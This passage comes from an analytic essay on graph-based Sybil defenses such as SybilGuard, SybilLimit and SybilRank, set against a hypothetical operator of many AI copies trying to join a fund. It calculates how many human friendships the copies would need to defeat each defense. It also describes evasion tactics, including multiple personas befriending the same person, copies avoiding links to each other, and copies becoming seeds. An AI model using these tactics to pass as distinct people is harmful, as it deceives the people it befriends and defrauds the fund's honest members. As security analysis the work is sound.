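Suppose ten different people have each vouched for a different copy, and those ten copies have vouched for all the rest. If *k* is ten, no copies get in, because those ten copies cut off all the others, and each of the ten is cut off by its one human friend and the other nine. If *k* is nine, all 10,000 can get in, provided the ten people have separate routes to the trusted nodes. Advogato would admit a few copies in both cases. The cut test admits none until the operator has enough separate links to people, and then it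 doesn't limit how many copies can get in.

A fund could set *k* high to be safe, but that would also keep out some honest people. With *k* at ten, anyone with ten or fewer friends stays out unless one of those friends is trusted from the start.

### Who picks the seeds, and who gets left out

A well-chosen trust calculation can make copies' vouches for each other worthless. Ten thousand copies then have no more influence than their attack edges can carry, so the danger depends on how many of those edges the operator wins and how much influence each one carries. This protection has two drawbacks.

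Whoever picks the seeds has a great deal of power. In Advogato, the choice of seed also determines who has the largest capacities, and therefore whose mistakes do the most harm. Levien wrote the seed into the software and reported that this had caused no trouble in practice but remained a concern. If a copy became a seed, its operator could admit other copies without gaining any attack edges.

Letting every member act as their own seed, as SybilGuard does with its random routes, takes that power away from any central party. But members may then disagree about who belongs, which is awkward for a fund that has to pay everyone from one list. Prost cites research on the review site Epinions that found a significant share of users were controversial, so even carefully chosen seeds may settle real disputes in favour of their friends.

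The other drawback is that people with few connections can be shut out. Alvisi and colleagues examined a map of 63,392 Facebook users in New Orleans and estimated its conductance at 0.02, which means that only about 2% of some large group's links went outside the group. Suppose forty honest people have 20 friends each, and 2% of those 800 links, or 16, connect them to the rest of the fund. If each link can carry one unit, at most 16 of the forty people get in, the same limit that forty copies with 16 attack edges would face. Doubling the capacity of each link could admit 32 of them, but it would also double the number of copies that could get in.

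## How SybilGuard and SybilLimit work

In SybilGuard and SybilLimit, every member acts as their own seed. Each member's software has a record of only that member's friends, and nobody has to hold a map of the whole trust graph. Suppose Ana has to decide whether to deal with Omar, a stranger to her and her friends. Her software compares the paths her messages take through the graph with the paths his take, and accepts him if enough of them meet. Ana is the verifier here and Omar is the suspect, but every member plays both parts at different times.

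### Fixed routes

SybilGuard fixes the choices of a random walk in advance. Each member's software creates a random table that determines which friend a message goes to next, based on which friend it came from. Messages from two different friends never go to the same friend. If Ella's friends are Ben, Dev and an AI copy, her table might send messages from Ben to the copy, from Dev to Ben, and from the copy to Dev. The table stays the same until she gains or loses a friend. A path that follows these tables is called a random route.

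Because the tables are random, a single route behaves almost exactly like a random walk. But two routes merge if they cross the same edge in the same direction, since everyone after that point forwards them the same way. You can also trace any route backwards. If Ella passes a route to Dev, it must have come from the copy, because her table sends him no others.

So only one route can cross a given edge in a given direction on its first step, only one on its second, and so on. If every route is *w* steps long, at most *w* routes can cross that edge in that direction. Both of SybilGuard's guarantees depend on this limit.

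### Registering keys and crossing routes

Every member creates a private key for signing messages and a public key that lets others check the signature. An operator can create a million such pairs but is limited by the number of places where members can register them.

Each member keeps a table with *w* lines for each of their edges. Line 1 holds the key of the friend at the other end, line 2 holds the key of the person two steps back along the route, and so on. To fill these tables, each member passes theirs to the next friend on the route, who moves every key down a line, drops the last one and puts the sender's key at the top. Once the tables stop changing, everyone on Omar's routes has his key, and his software has a record of who they are.

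When Omar asks Ana to accept him, he sends her the list of people on his routes. If Chloe is on his list and also on one of Ana's routes, Ana's software asks Chloe whether she has Omar's key. Ana has one route along each of her edges, and she accepts Omar if a majority of them cross his in this way.

Two honest members' routes probably cross for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. Two random samples of about √*n* members from a network of *n* are likely to have someone in common. Each person on a route is a friend of the one before, so the route isn't an independent sample, but in a fast-mixing graph someone about log *n* steps further on is close to a random choice. A route of about √*n* log *n* steps therefore contains about √*n* nearly independent members. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, 1,906 steps were enough for 95% of pairs of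 single routes to cross in a network of a million. A network of 10,000 needed 197 steps, and a network of 100 needed 24.

Starting a route along every edge also stops a copy from keeping an old registration when its route changes. Suppose a copy registers a key along a route, and then Ella makes a new friend and her table changes. Without those extra routes, the copy could register a second key along the new path while the first stayed on the old one. With a route along every edge, each line in an honest member's table belongs to exactly one route, so the new owner's key overwrites the old one.

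### What one attack edge lets in

Suppose Ella's friendship with the copy is the only attack edge, and the operator has a million other copies. That copy can send Ella a list with a different copy's key on each of its *w* lines. Ella's software passes the list to Dev, whose software puts Ella's key at the top and drops the last line, so Dev's table holds the keys of *w* – 1 copies. The next person's table holds one fewer of the copies' keys, and after *w* steps none are left.

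If Ana's route stays among people, the copies' routes can meet it only by passing through Ella. They have all merged by then, so they reach Ana's route at the same person and along the same edge. That person's table has only *w* lines, so Ana's route can accept at most *w* copies. With *g* attack edges, the limit is *gw*, however many copies the operator runs.

This argument fails if Ana's own route crosses an attack edge, which Yu and colleagues call escaping. The copies then control the rest of the route and can pretend it meets any number of other copies.

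The same count shows how often this happens. Take the edge from Ella to the copy and trace routes backwards from it. Only one route can leave through it on its first step, one on its second step, and so on up to *w*. With *g* attack edges, at most *gw* routes can escape. If each of the *n* honest members starts one route, the chance that a randomly chosen member's route escapes is therefore

$$\Pr[\text{escape}] \le \frac{gw}{n}$$

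Yu and colleagues prove the same bound for ordinary random walks. The bound holds wherever the attack edges are, although people near those edges face a much higher risk than average.

The bound is pessimistic when people have many friends. In the simulated network of a million, honest members had about 22 million routes in total, one for each edge of each member. With 2,500 attack edges and 1,906 steps, at most about a fifth of those routes could leave the honest part of the network. Majority voting offsets most of that damage, since 99.8% of honest members still had most of their routes entirely among honest members. The other 0.2% were mostly people next to several attack edges.

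SybilGuard's weakness is its long routes. Each extra step lets the copies register one more identity through each attack edge and gives honest routes another chance to cross into the copies' part of the graph. At nearly 2,000 copies per attack edge, about 500 attack edges are enough for the copies to match a million people in number.

### SybilLimit's short routes

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) replaced the long routes with many short ones. Each route is about as long as the mixing time, or about log *n* steps. Each member has about √*m* routes, where *m* is the number of edges between honest members. In the simulated network of a million members, each member had 10,000 routes of ten steps.

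Someone with 20 friends can't start 10,000 different routes from one forwarding table, so the software uses thousands of independent tables, all generated from a single stored random number. Within each table, routes still merge and can be traced back. Suspects' and verifiers' routes use separate sets of tables.

Only the last edge of each route matters. The person at the end of a suspect's route records the suspect's key under that edge's name. Ana can accept Omar only if one of her routes ends on the same edge as one of his and the person there confirms that his key is registered.

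SybilLimit compares edges instead of people because long random walks visit people with many connections more often than others, but are equally likely to end on any edge, in any graph. Ana's and Omar's final edges are therefore close to random draws from about 22 million possibilities, counting each edge once in each direction. With 10,000 draws each, they have between four and five matches on average, and the chance of having none is about 1%.

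Copies have far worse odds. In each table, one route enters through each attack edge and crosses at most *w* edges between people, and the operator can register a key on each of those edges. With *r* tables and *g* attack edges, the operator can make at most *grw* registrations, and does best by using a different copy for each one.

A registration helps only if one of Ana's routes ends on the same edge. Each of her *r* routes that stays among people ends on a nearly random edge, so the expected number of matches is at most

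$$r\times\frac{grw}{2m}=gw\times\frac{r^2}{2m}$$

Since *r* is a fixed multiple of √*m*, the last fraction is a constant, so at most a constant times *g* log *n* copies get in this way. The number of routes has to be about right, though. Ten times as many routes would make a match between Ana and Omar almost certain, but would also raise the limit on copies a hundredfold.

### The balance condition

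A short route is less likely to enter the Sybil region than a long one, but Ana now has 10,000 short routes, so some probably will. With 1,000 attack edges, about five would. The copies could then claim the final edges of those five routes as their own, and any number of copies could get in.

SybilLimit prevents this by capping how many suspects Ana can accept through each final edge. If she and Omar share three final edges that have already admitted 20, 15 and 11 suspects, her software counts him toward the third. It rejects him if that would take the edge's total above

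$$h\cdot\max(\log r,\ a)$$

where *a* is the average total across all her final edges and *h* is a constant. The simulations used *h* = 4.

A million honest members over 10,000 final edges average about 100 per edge, so the cap is about 400. The five escaping routes can then admit at most about 2,000 copies, or two for each of the 1,000 attack edges.

Copies can raise the cap only slightly by raising the average it depends on. For example, 2,000 copies spread over 10,000 edges raise the average by 0.2 and the cap by 0.8. If more copies fill the extra room, the cap rises again, but by much less, so the process soon stops. The harder part of the proof is showing that the cap rarely excludes honest members, because attackers can try to fill particular edges before honest suspects arrive.

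Ana's software doesn't know *m*, so it also has to work out how many routes it needs. It picks a test group by following short random routes, which mostly end at honest members. Then it keeps doubling the number of routes until it accepts about 95% of the group. Copies can make it stop too early only by creating false matches that help honest members get accepted. They can't tell which honest members are in the test group, so they have to help the others too.

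### The theorem and its lower limit

SybilLimit's main theorem assumes that the honest region is fast mixing and that *g* grows more slowly than *n*/log *n*. For any small constants *ε* and *δ*, at least (1 – *ε*)*n* honest members then have the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 – *δ*, each of them accepts

- at most *O*(log *n*) Sybil identities per attack edge, meaning no more than some constant times log *n*; and
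- at least (1 – *ε*)*n* honest members.

*Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (Yu, 2011) restates the theorem for networks that mix more slowly. If the mixing time is *t*, each attack edge lets in at most *O*(*t*) Sybil identities, as long as *g* grows more slowly than *n*/*t*. A network that takes three times as long to mix could therefore admit three times as many copies per attack edge, which is why tests of mixing on real graphs matter.

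The theorem leaves out a small fraction *ε* of honest members, most of whom are likely to be close to attack edges. Yu gives the example of someone with ten friends, only one of whom is honest. From that person's position in the graph, the Sybil region looks more like their own than the honest region does. Yu regards the loss of protection as a penalty that discourages people from making bad friends, but it won't deter someone who believes that the copies are people.

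Yu, Gibbons and colleagues also proved that no method based only on mixing time can do much better than SybilLimit. An attacker can attach a small group of copies, of the same constant size, to each attack edge of any fast-mixing network, and the enlarged network will still be fast mixing. Such a method can't distinguish it from an honest network of the same size, so it has to accept the copies. It will therefore accept at least a constant number of Sybil identities per attack edge, which means SybilLimit is within a factor of log *n* of the best possible result.

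For an operator of AI copies, this lower limit may matter more than the upper one. Better routes or stricter caps could reduce the number of copies accepted through each human friendship, but they couldn't exclude a copy with its own human friend. If each of 10,000 copies made one human friend, the operator would hardly need the copies to vouch for each other.

### The simulated figures

Yu and colleagues compared the two designs on a synthetic social network with a million honest members.

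| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges above which the guarantee is lost | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges at which Sybil identities equal honest members | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

Between 500 and 15,000 attack edges, SybilGuard still limits the number of copies, but the limit is higher than the number of people. Above 15,000, more than half of its routes cross into the copies' part of the graph, and it offers no guarantee. With SybilLimit, the limit rises above the number of people and the guarantee ends at about the same number of attack edges.

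SybilLimit accepted a similar number of copies per attack edge in much smaller networks, about 10 to 20 in samples of 100 members. If that rate held for the fund with 1,000 people, ten attack edges would let in 100 to 200 copies, which would have 9% to 17% of the votes. About 50 to 100 attack edges would let in as many copies as there are people.

### GateKeeper

GateKeeper, a decentralized successor to SumUp, has a tighter bound when there are few attack edges. The verifier's software chooses some starting members by random walks. Each starting member hands out tickets, much as SumUp's vote collector does. Everyone who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among friends farther out. The verifier accepts a suspect who receives tickets from enough of the starting members.

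According to Yu, GateKeeper accepts at most *O*(log *g*) Sybil identities per attack edge, compared with SybilLimit's *O*(log *n*), as long as *g* is at most about *n*/log *n*. If *g* stays fixed, GateKeeper's limit per attack edge doesn't rise as the network grows. In experiments with 60 attack edges on networks of about 500,000 members, GateKeeper let in far fewer Sybil identities than SybilLimit.

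This requires a second assumption, that the honest region is "reasonably balanced". In a balanced network, if you search outward from each member in turn, stopping each search once it has covered half of the honest members, nearly everyone turns up in a substantial share of the searches. Yu knew of no theoretical evidence that social networks have this property, although GateKeeper worked well on several large ones.

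GateKeeper's advantage also shrinks as attackers win more links, so copies that are good at making friends would remove much of it. If *g* grows in proportion to √*n*, for example, log *g* is about half of log *n*, and the two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

### What the designs assume about friends

These results limit the number of copies per attack edge, but not the number of attack edges. Yu and colleagues consider several ways an attacker might get more edges. Passing the secret key for one friendship to other identities doesn't add an edge. If she takes over an honest member's account, she gains at most that member's friends, and SybilGuard limits how many friends a member can have. If she controls many hacked computers, only those that already belong to members help her.

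Malory can also make more friends. SybilGuard has no mechanism to prevent this and relies on it being hard to do on a large scale. In the simulations by Yu and colleagues, the 2,500 attack edges came from about 100 attackers, so each attacker had to win about 25 human friends. If 10,000 AI copies could each do the same, they would have 250,000 attack edges, well past the point where SybilLimit's guarantee no longer holds.

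A second assumption is that each user, honest or malicious, is a single human being. Yu and colleagues write that "By definition, a user is distinct." They then hold that an honest user, Alice, will share an edge with at most one of the identities of a malicious user, Malory, however many Malory creates. The number of attack edges, *g*, therefore can't exceed the number of pairs of a malicious user and an honest user who trust each other. With one Malory and 1,000 honest people, *g* could never be more than 1,000.

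Yu and colleagues credit this limit to SybilGuard's authentication, but the secret keys can't enforce it alone. They stop Malory's second identity from using her first friendship, but she could still introduce herself to Alice again as Martha and agree on a second key. Alice would normally recognise her face or voice, especially if they exchange the key by phone, as Yu and colleagues suggest. Malory has only one of each, and she would also have to keep two life stories consistent for as long as both friendships lasted.

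AI copies don't have this difficulty. Five copies of one model could befriend Alice as a retired nurse, a chess partner, a fellow gardener, a student and a cousin of a former colleague. Each could have its own voice and memory of their conversations, and Alice could agree on a separate key with each. None of the copies would have shared a key or broken any rule of the protocol. SybilGuard would correctly count five edges, even though they all connect Alice to copies run by the same operator.

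SybilLimit's theorem would still be true, because it applies to any number of attack edges. But the claim that this number doesn't depend on how many identities the attacker has would no longer hold. If each of *N* copies sends *q* friend requests and people accept a share *p* of them, the number of attack edges is *g* = *Nqp*, even if many of the requests go to the same people. Doubling the number of copies doubles *g*, as long as people keep accepting at the same rate.

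Copies can gain only so much by befriending the same person many times. If Alice has 20 human friends, her forwarding table has only 20 outgoing edges to people, and each is matched to only one incoming edge. So even if she befriends 100 copies, at most 20 of their routes can pass through her to other people in any one table. At worst, the copies gain as much as if they had taken over her account.

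However, a person who befriends a second copy can also do a lot of damage. Suppose 50 people in the fund have each befriended one copy and SybilLimit lets in ten copies per attack edge. About 500 copies get in, half the number of people in the fund. If each of those 50 people befriends a second copy, the number of copies rises to nearly 1,000 without the operator having to fool anyone new.

The failure of this assumption also weakens Yu's answer to an attack that Viswanath and colleagues identified in 2010, in which the attacker concentrates attack edges around one chosen member. Yu concedes that the chosen member loses protection but argues that an attacker can't do this to everyone at once, because the number of attack edges is fixed. If every new copy can make its own friends, the number isn't fixed, and an operator could target many members this way at once.

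Yu accepts that ordinary online friendships are too weak for these defenses, since people often befriend strangers. As one remedy, Yu suggests keeping only the online friendships that show signs of real trust, such as video chats, regular written conversations, or long exchanges about personal matters. Ella has chatted with her AI companion for months, so their friendship could easily qualify through regular written conversations, and probably through long personal exchanges too.

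## How many links to people the copies need

In a network of a million people, SybilLimit's guarantee stops holding at about 100,000 attack edges, or one for every ten people. An operator could reach that limit with 5,000 copies that each make 20 human friends. At about ten accepted copies per attack edge, those 5,000 could get some 995,000 others accepted that have no human friends. Past the limit, SybilLimit doesn't cap the number of accepted copies at all.

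The simulated network had about 11 million friendships, so 100,000 attack edges would add less than 1% to the total. Far fewer copies could overwhelm the fund. Three to five copies with 20 human friends each would have the 50 to 100 attack edges that could let in as many copies as there are people.

An operator can also give every copy a human friend of its own. Suppose a defense accepts at most *b* copies per attack edge, and there are *N* copies with an average of *f* human friends each. There are then *Nf* attack edges, so the number of copies that get in is at most

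$$b \times Nf$$

This limit keeps copies out only if it is smaller than *N*, that is, if *f* is below 1/*b*. For SybilLimit, *b* is about 10, so the limit no longer keeps any out once there is one human friend for every ten copies.

The copies can reach that point without breaking any of SybilLimit's assumptions. If 10,000 copies each befriend one person in the network of a million, they create 10,000 attack edges, a tenth of what SybilLimit tolerates. Its guarantee still holds, but it only limits the number of accepted copies to about 100,000, so the operator's 10,000 could all be accepted.

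### When the sparse cut disappears

The figure of 100,000 attack edges applies to one design. Alvisi and colleagues looked for the point at which the whole graph's conductance no longer reveals the attack.

Their attacker builds a copy of the honest graph, as in Cheng and Friedman's proof, then proposes *m* links between the two graphs, where *m* is the number of friendships among the people. Members of both graphs get proposals in proportion to how many friends they have. A share *p* of the proposals succeeds, which gives about *pm* attack edges.

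Most measures of a social network don't reveal this attack, though conductance is much harder to disguise. The distribution of friend counts keeps its shape even if the copies have no attack edges. With just one attack edge, the longest distance between any two members at most doubles. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a member's friends are also friends with each other, changes too little to stand out.

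The New Orleans Facebook graph has 816,886 friendships, and its conductance was 0.020 before the attack. With *p* at 0.01, the copies gained 8,119 attack edges and the conductance fell to 0.005, a clear warning sign. With *p* at 0.10, they gained 81,434 attack edges and the conductance was 0.020, the same as before the attack.

The definition of conductance explains why it recovered. In the weaker attack, the copies' edge counts add up to about 1.64 million. The attack edges are 0.5% of that total, so the sparsest cut in the graph separates the people from the copies. In the stronger attack, they are 4.7%. Some large groups of real users have only 2% of their links leading out, so a program that looks for the sparsest cut will no longer find the boundary between people and copies. To reach 4.7%, the average copy needs only 1.3 human friends, alongside about 26 friends among the copies.

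Alvisi and colleagues also proved a general result. If the people have *m* friendships and their part of the graph has conductance *φ*, then an attacker who places at least

$$\varphi\, m \ln\frac{1}{\varphi}$$

attack edges in this random way, and no more than *m*, can keep the conductance of the whole graph close to its old level. The copies' region must be at least as well knit as the people's, but it can be much smaller. For the Facebook graph, the formula gives 0.020 × 816,886 × ln 50, or about 64,000 attack edges, which is one per user. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, so this is only an order of magnitude, but the experiment fits it. The attack with 8,119 edges was easy to see and the one with 81,434 was not.

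The same calculation for the other networks in the study gives smaller numbers:

| Network | Members | Conductance before the attack | With *p* = 0.01 | With *p* = 0.10 | Attack edges per member, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, New Orleans | 63,392 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| WikiTalk (Wikipedia editors) | 92,117 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.053 | 0.6 |
| Epinions (product reviewers) | 26,588 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.3 |
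| DBLP (scientific co-authors) | 718,115 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.031 | 0.3 |

Members of the other three networks have about eight links on average, compared with 26 on Facebook, so the copies need fewer links to blend in. In all three, the stronger attack raised the conductance. Random attack edges also create new routes between human communities that had few ties to each other.

SybilLimit fails well before the cut disappears. Alvisi and colleagues used it to rank everyone in a trimmed version of the Facebook graph by how far one member should trust them, and checked what share of the top-ranked members were honest. The ranking was very good with *p* at 0.01 (about 6,300 attack edges, or one for every six or seven people), but it got worse quickly as *p* rose. A method that only tries to white-list one member's community did about as well at 0.05 as SybilLimit did at 0.01.

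An operator therefore needs between one link for every ten people and one link per person. On the Facebook graph, 3,200 copies with 20 human friends each would together have the 64,000 links in the formula, although the theorem assumes the links are spread across all the copies.

### Fake accounts on RenRen

The twin attack is theoretical, and real attackers have done something simpler. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied about 660,000 fake accounts that the Chinese social network RenRen had banned by February 2011. RenRen gave them access to its internal records, including friend requests and the time each friendship began.

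More than 70% of the fake accounts on RenRen had no link to any other fake, although designers of graph-based defenses had expected fakes to link to each other in tight groups. The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, most of them tiny, and every group had more links to real users than links among its own members. The largest contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 links to real users. On average, each fake in that group was linked to about 155 real users and four other fakes.

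Even those few links between fakes seem to have been accidents. An attacker who wanted the fakes to make each other look respectable would have linked them first and approached real users afterwards. But in a sample of 1,000 fakes from the largest group, links to other fakes appeared at random points in nearly every account's history. Yang and colleagues examined three programs that people used to run fake accounts on RenRen. The programs sent friend requests from the fakes to popular users. Those users sometimes included other fakes that had gathered many friends, and fakes accept nearly every request.

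Fakes with no link between them still promoted the same spam blogs at about the same times, which suggests that a single operator ran them. This kind of coordination does not show up in the trust graph.

RenRen had 220 million users, and the largest group of fakes had fewer than one link to a real user (an attack edge) for every ten users, which is still scarce by SybilLimit's standards. The group had 63,541 fakes with 155 attack edges each. At ten fakes per attack edge, SybilLimit's limit would have been nearly 100 million fakes, so a limit per attack edge is no use against fakes with this many links.

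The data cover only the fakes that RenRen caught. Yang and colleagues' detector found about 15% of them, partly by looking for accounts whose friends didn't know each other, so it would tend to find isolated fakes. RenRen caught the other 85% by other methods, such as spam filters, user complaints and checks for many sign-ups from one internet address. Yang and colleagues don't claim that fakes behave this way everywhere. RenRen's spammers also had a special reason to collect human friends, because by default only a friend could post on a user's page. Copies that wanted payments from the fund could stop at one or two human friends each.

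Alvisi and colleagues simulated the RenRen pattern on their Facebook graph and measured how often a randomly chosen honest user ranked above a randomly chosen fake. A perfect method would score 1, and random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Chance that the honest user ranked higher |
|---|---|
| GateKeeper | 0.49 |
| SybilLimit | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | 0.44 |
| Personalised PageRank | 0.37 |
| Mislove's community detection | 0.34 |

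All five did worse than a coin toss. A likely reason is that the fakes had friends all over the network, so they were easier to reach from a random starting point than a real person whose friends all belong to one remote circle.

Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu, in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, call guarantees per attack edge "empty" if some people will befriend anyone. They make the weaker assumption that a random fraction of honest people are gullible and accept any number of fakes, while everyone else refuses them all. Fakes can then have as many friends as they like, but those friends will be scattered, whereas a real person in the core of a network usually has many friends who are close to each other in age, town, work or outlook. Under this assumption, a method can certify people in the core without letting in any fakes. It can't certify people at the edges of the network,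 because they look the same as RenRen's fakes in the graph.

That shifts the question from how many human friends a copy has to whether those friends belong to the same group. A copy that joined a chess club's online group and befriended 20 of its members would pass. The assumption therefore still depends on most people refusing copies' friend requests.

### Clustered fakes on Tuenti

The best field evidence for these defenses comes from Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues tested a method called SybilRank on Tuenti's complete friendship graph from August 2011.

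SybilRank starts by giving trust to chosen members, called seeds. At each step, every member passes all their trust to their friends in equal parts. The process stops after about log *n* steps, when trust has spread through the honest region but little has crossed the attack edges. SybilRank then divides each member's trust by their number of friends, so that popularity alone doesn't help, and ranks everyone by the result. If the attack edges fall at random and the honest region is fast mixing, at most *O*(log *n*) fakes per attack edge rank above real people. SybilLimit's bound has the same form.

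Tuenti had 14 full-time employees checking accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. The employees also checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000 in SybilRank's ranking, starting at the bottom. Nearly all the accounts in the first block were fake, as were about 90% of those in the first four blocks. Cao and colleagues estimate that checking those 200,000 accounts would take 570 hours of work, while finding the same number of fakes through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

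Above the first 200,000 accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues attributed this to fakes that had made many links to real users and so ranked well. They had an estimate of how many fakes SybilRank missed, but Tuenti kept it confidential. The test therefore shows that SybilRank is very good at finding fakes with few human friends, but not what share of all the fakes those were.

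Another difference was that anyone could join RenRen, while Tuenti required an invitation. Every fake on Tuenti therefore began with a link to whoever had invited it. Fewer than 70,000 of Tuenti's accounts had no links, and many of its fakes were densely connected to each other.

Links among fakes made them easier for SybilRank to catch. In one set of simulations, Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of Facebook users and raised the number of links each fake had to other fakes from 4 to 40. EigenTrust became less accurate because fakes could raise each other's scores. SybilRank became more accurate because the added links lowered the conductance of the fakes' region, which is the share of the fakes' links that lead to real users. With 1,000 of these attack edges, conductance falls from about 5% to about 0.5%.

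So against SybilRank, an operator would do best to have its copies vouch for each other as little as possible and to work on getting links to real people instead. The copies wouldn't need many of these links. When the 5,000 fakes in the simulation had 1,500 attack edges (links to honest users), or about one for every three fakes, a random honest user outranked a random fake only 70% of the time.

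### Real networks mix slowly

These defenses also assume that the honest region is fast mixing. SybilLimit's experiments used routes of 10 to 15 steps. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim calculated how many steps a random walk needs to mix on 15 social networks. They counted a walk as mixed once the chance of finding it in any group of members was within ten percentage points of its long-run value.

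Walks on large samples from Facebook, YouTube and DBLP took between 100 and about 400 steps to mix. Walks on samples from LiveJournal, a blogging site, took 1,500 to 2,500. These figures are for the worst starting points. Walks from most members mixed sooner, but generally still took more than 15 steps.

The general form of SybilLimit's theorem implies that a slower network, which needs longer routes, helps the copies. If the network of a million needed routes of 100 steps instead of ten, each attack edge would let in roughly 100 copies, and the guarantee would end at about 10,000 attack edges instead of 100,000. An operator would then need 500 copies with 20 human friends each. With routes of 400 steps, the operator would need only 125 such copies.

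Mohaisen and colleagues found that networks built on real acquaintance tend to mix especially slowly. Networks of physicists who had written papers together needed 200 to 400 steps, even though the largest had only about 11,000 members. Yu advises counting only friendships with signs of real trust. That should reduce the number of attack edges, but it is also likely to leave a graph that mixes more slowly, so each remaining attack edge may let in more copies.

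SybilRank works better because it requires only that the honest region mixes faster than the whole graph. Cao and colleagues found signs of this difference on Tuenti. Within each large community, random walks from ordinary users mostly settled in under 100 steps, while walks from known fakes took much longer. A copy with many human friends would reduce that difference.

### People who get shut out

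Keeping the routes short despite slow mixing protects against copies but also excludes some honest people. Ana's routes may never reach the part of the network that contains Omar's friends, and she would then reject him.

The SybilLimit paper avoided much of this problem by trimming its test graphs. It removed everyone with fewer than five friends, then anyone left with fewer than five as a result, and so on. Trimming speeds up mixing, but the defense in effect treats everyone removed as a Sybil. When Alvisi and colleagues applied the same rule to their four networks, it removed 36% of the Facebook users, 73% of the DBLP authors, 79% of the Epinions members and 86% of the Wikipedia editors.

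A fund that used this rule would reject a person with four friends and keep a copy with 20 human friends. The rule would also affect newcomers most, because real people who have just joined have few links. Cao and colleagues left very recent members out of their ranking at Tuenti for this reason.

Separate communities cause a similar problem. Viswanath, Post and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and other schemes and found that they all essentially rank members by how well connected they are to a trusted one. In practice, this ranking picks out the trusted member's community. An attacker who knows where the communities are can exploit this by attaching the copies as one more loosely connected community.

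Viswanath and colleagues also found that an ordinary community-detection program, written by Mislove, did about as well as the specialised defenses. The program starts with one member and keeps adding whichever neighbour gives the group the lowest conductance. Alvisi and colleagues showed that two attack edges can defeat this program.

Suppose the program starts with Ella, whose human friends all have at least four friends each. Two copies have befriended her, and behind them is a long chain of other copies, each linked to the two before it and the two after it. The program adds the first copy first, because that copy has only three links and so gives the lowest conductance. Each later copy has two links into the group and two out of it, so adding it lowers the conductance further: the group grows while the number of outgoing links stays the same. Adding one of Ella's human friends would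 always give a higher conductance, because only one of that friend's links leads into the group. The program therefore adds every copy in the chain, even a million of them, before it adds another person.

A better remedy for separate communities is to put seeds in all of them. In simulations with five loosely connected communities, Cao and colleagues got more accurate rankings when they spread 50 seeds evenly than when they put them all in one community. On Tuenti, a program divided the graph into 595 communities. Staff then inspected four accounts in each and chose as seeds the ones that seemed real. In such inspections, staff compare photos with stated ages, read posts and look at friends. An AI copy with a plausible face and a long history of posts might well pass and become a seed.

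### Friend requests as evidence

Researchers have since moved away from relying on a sparse cut alone. *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) surveys dozens of methods and cites the RenRen study as a reason to doubt that fakes stay apart from real users. Newer systems combine the graph with other evidence, such as whether accounts were registered with the same phone number or IP address, or when they post. Many train neural networks on accounts already labelled as real or fake.

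The labels used to test detection methods can be wrong. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan give the example of research that counted deleted accounts as fake and surviving ones as real, although the best fakes can survive for years and real people close accounts too. A method can score well on such data and still miss the fakes that matter most. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan also warn in their survey that generative AI can produce convincing photos, biographies and posts, but they consider the graph harder to manipulate because the person who receives a friend request decides whether to accept it.

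Some newer methods use that decision directly. Facebook's SybilEdge looks at which users a new account tries to befriend and how they respond, and it doesn't rely on fakes having few human friends. *Friend or Faux* (2020) reports that SybilEdge scored above 0.9, even for accounts that had sent only a few requests. SybilLimit scored 0.45 on the same scale against the RenRen pattern, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different data and SybilEdge had learned from known fakes.

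Another method, Íntegro, predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and uses this in its ranking. *Íntegro* (2017) presents the method as a response to attackers' ability to befriend large numbers of real users with simple tricks, which invalidates the assumption behind the older defenses. According to Boshmaf (2016), Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank when Tuenti used it, and its predictions about victims only have to be better than chance.

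These methods suit a company that can see every friend request, including rejected ones. SybilGuard and SybilLimit have no such central record. The newer methods also work only if fakes and people differ in whom they approach or in how those users respond. Schonebeck and colleagues warn that many behavioural tests work only against attackers who don't understand honest users well enough to imitate them. If a copy approached the same people as a human newcomer would, and they accepted it just as often, SybilEdge could not tell it from a person.

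## Whether AI copies can win those links

In 2008, Yu and colleagues judged that an attacker would struggle to make real friends on a large scale. Whether that still holds depends on what a system counts as a friend. The systems described so far accept links of four different strengths:

- **An accepted request.** Someone clicks "accept", as on Facebook, RenRen or Tuenti.
- **Regular conversation.** Two parties exchange messages for weeks or months, which Yu suggests as a sign of real trust.
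- **A vouch.** Someone puts on record that they trust the other party or believe it to be a separate participant.
- **A meeting in person.** The Ğ1's licence expects members to know each other in real life before they certify each other.

Automated accounts have been getting people to accept their friend requests since at least 2011, and AI models can now keep up regular conversation. Nobody appears to have measured whether people would vouch for an AI copy, which can't meet them in person.

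### Accepted requests

*The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) reported an eight-week experiment with 102 automated Facebook accounts, called socialbots. The bots had attractive profile photos and posted random quotations as status updates, but they couldn't hold a conversation.

The bots first befriended each other so that their profiles wouldn't look empty. Then they sent requests to 5,053 users picked at random, and 19.3% accepted. Bots with female profiles did better than bots with male ones (22.3% against 15.9%). Next, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends, and 54.6% accepted. Among people who had many friends in common with a bot, the rate reached 80%. By the end, the bots had 3,055 human friends, or about 30 each, and real users had sent them another 331 requests.

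The acceptance rate *p* therefore isn't fixed. At 19.3%, a copy must send about 104 requests to win 20 friends, but at 54.6% it needs only 37. The later requests also go to people who know each other, so a copy's friends increasingly come from the same circles. This weakens the method of Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu, which relies on a fake's friends being scattered.

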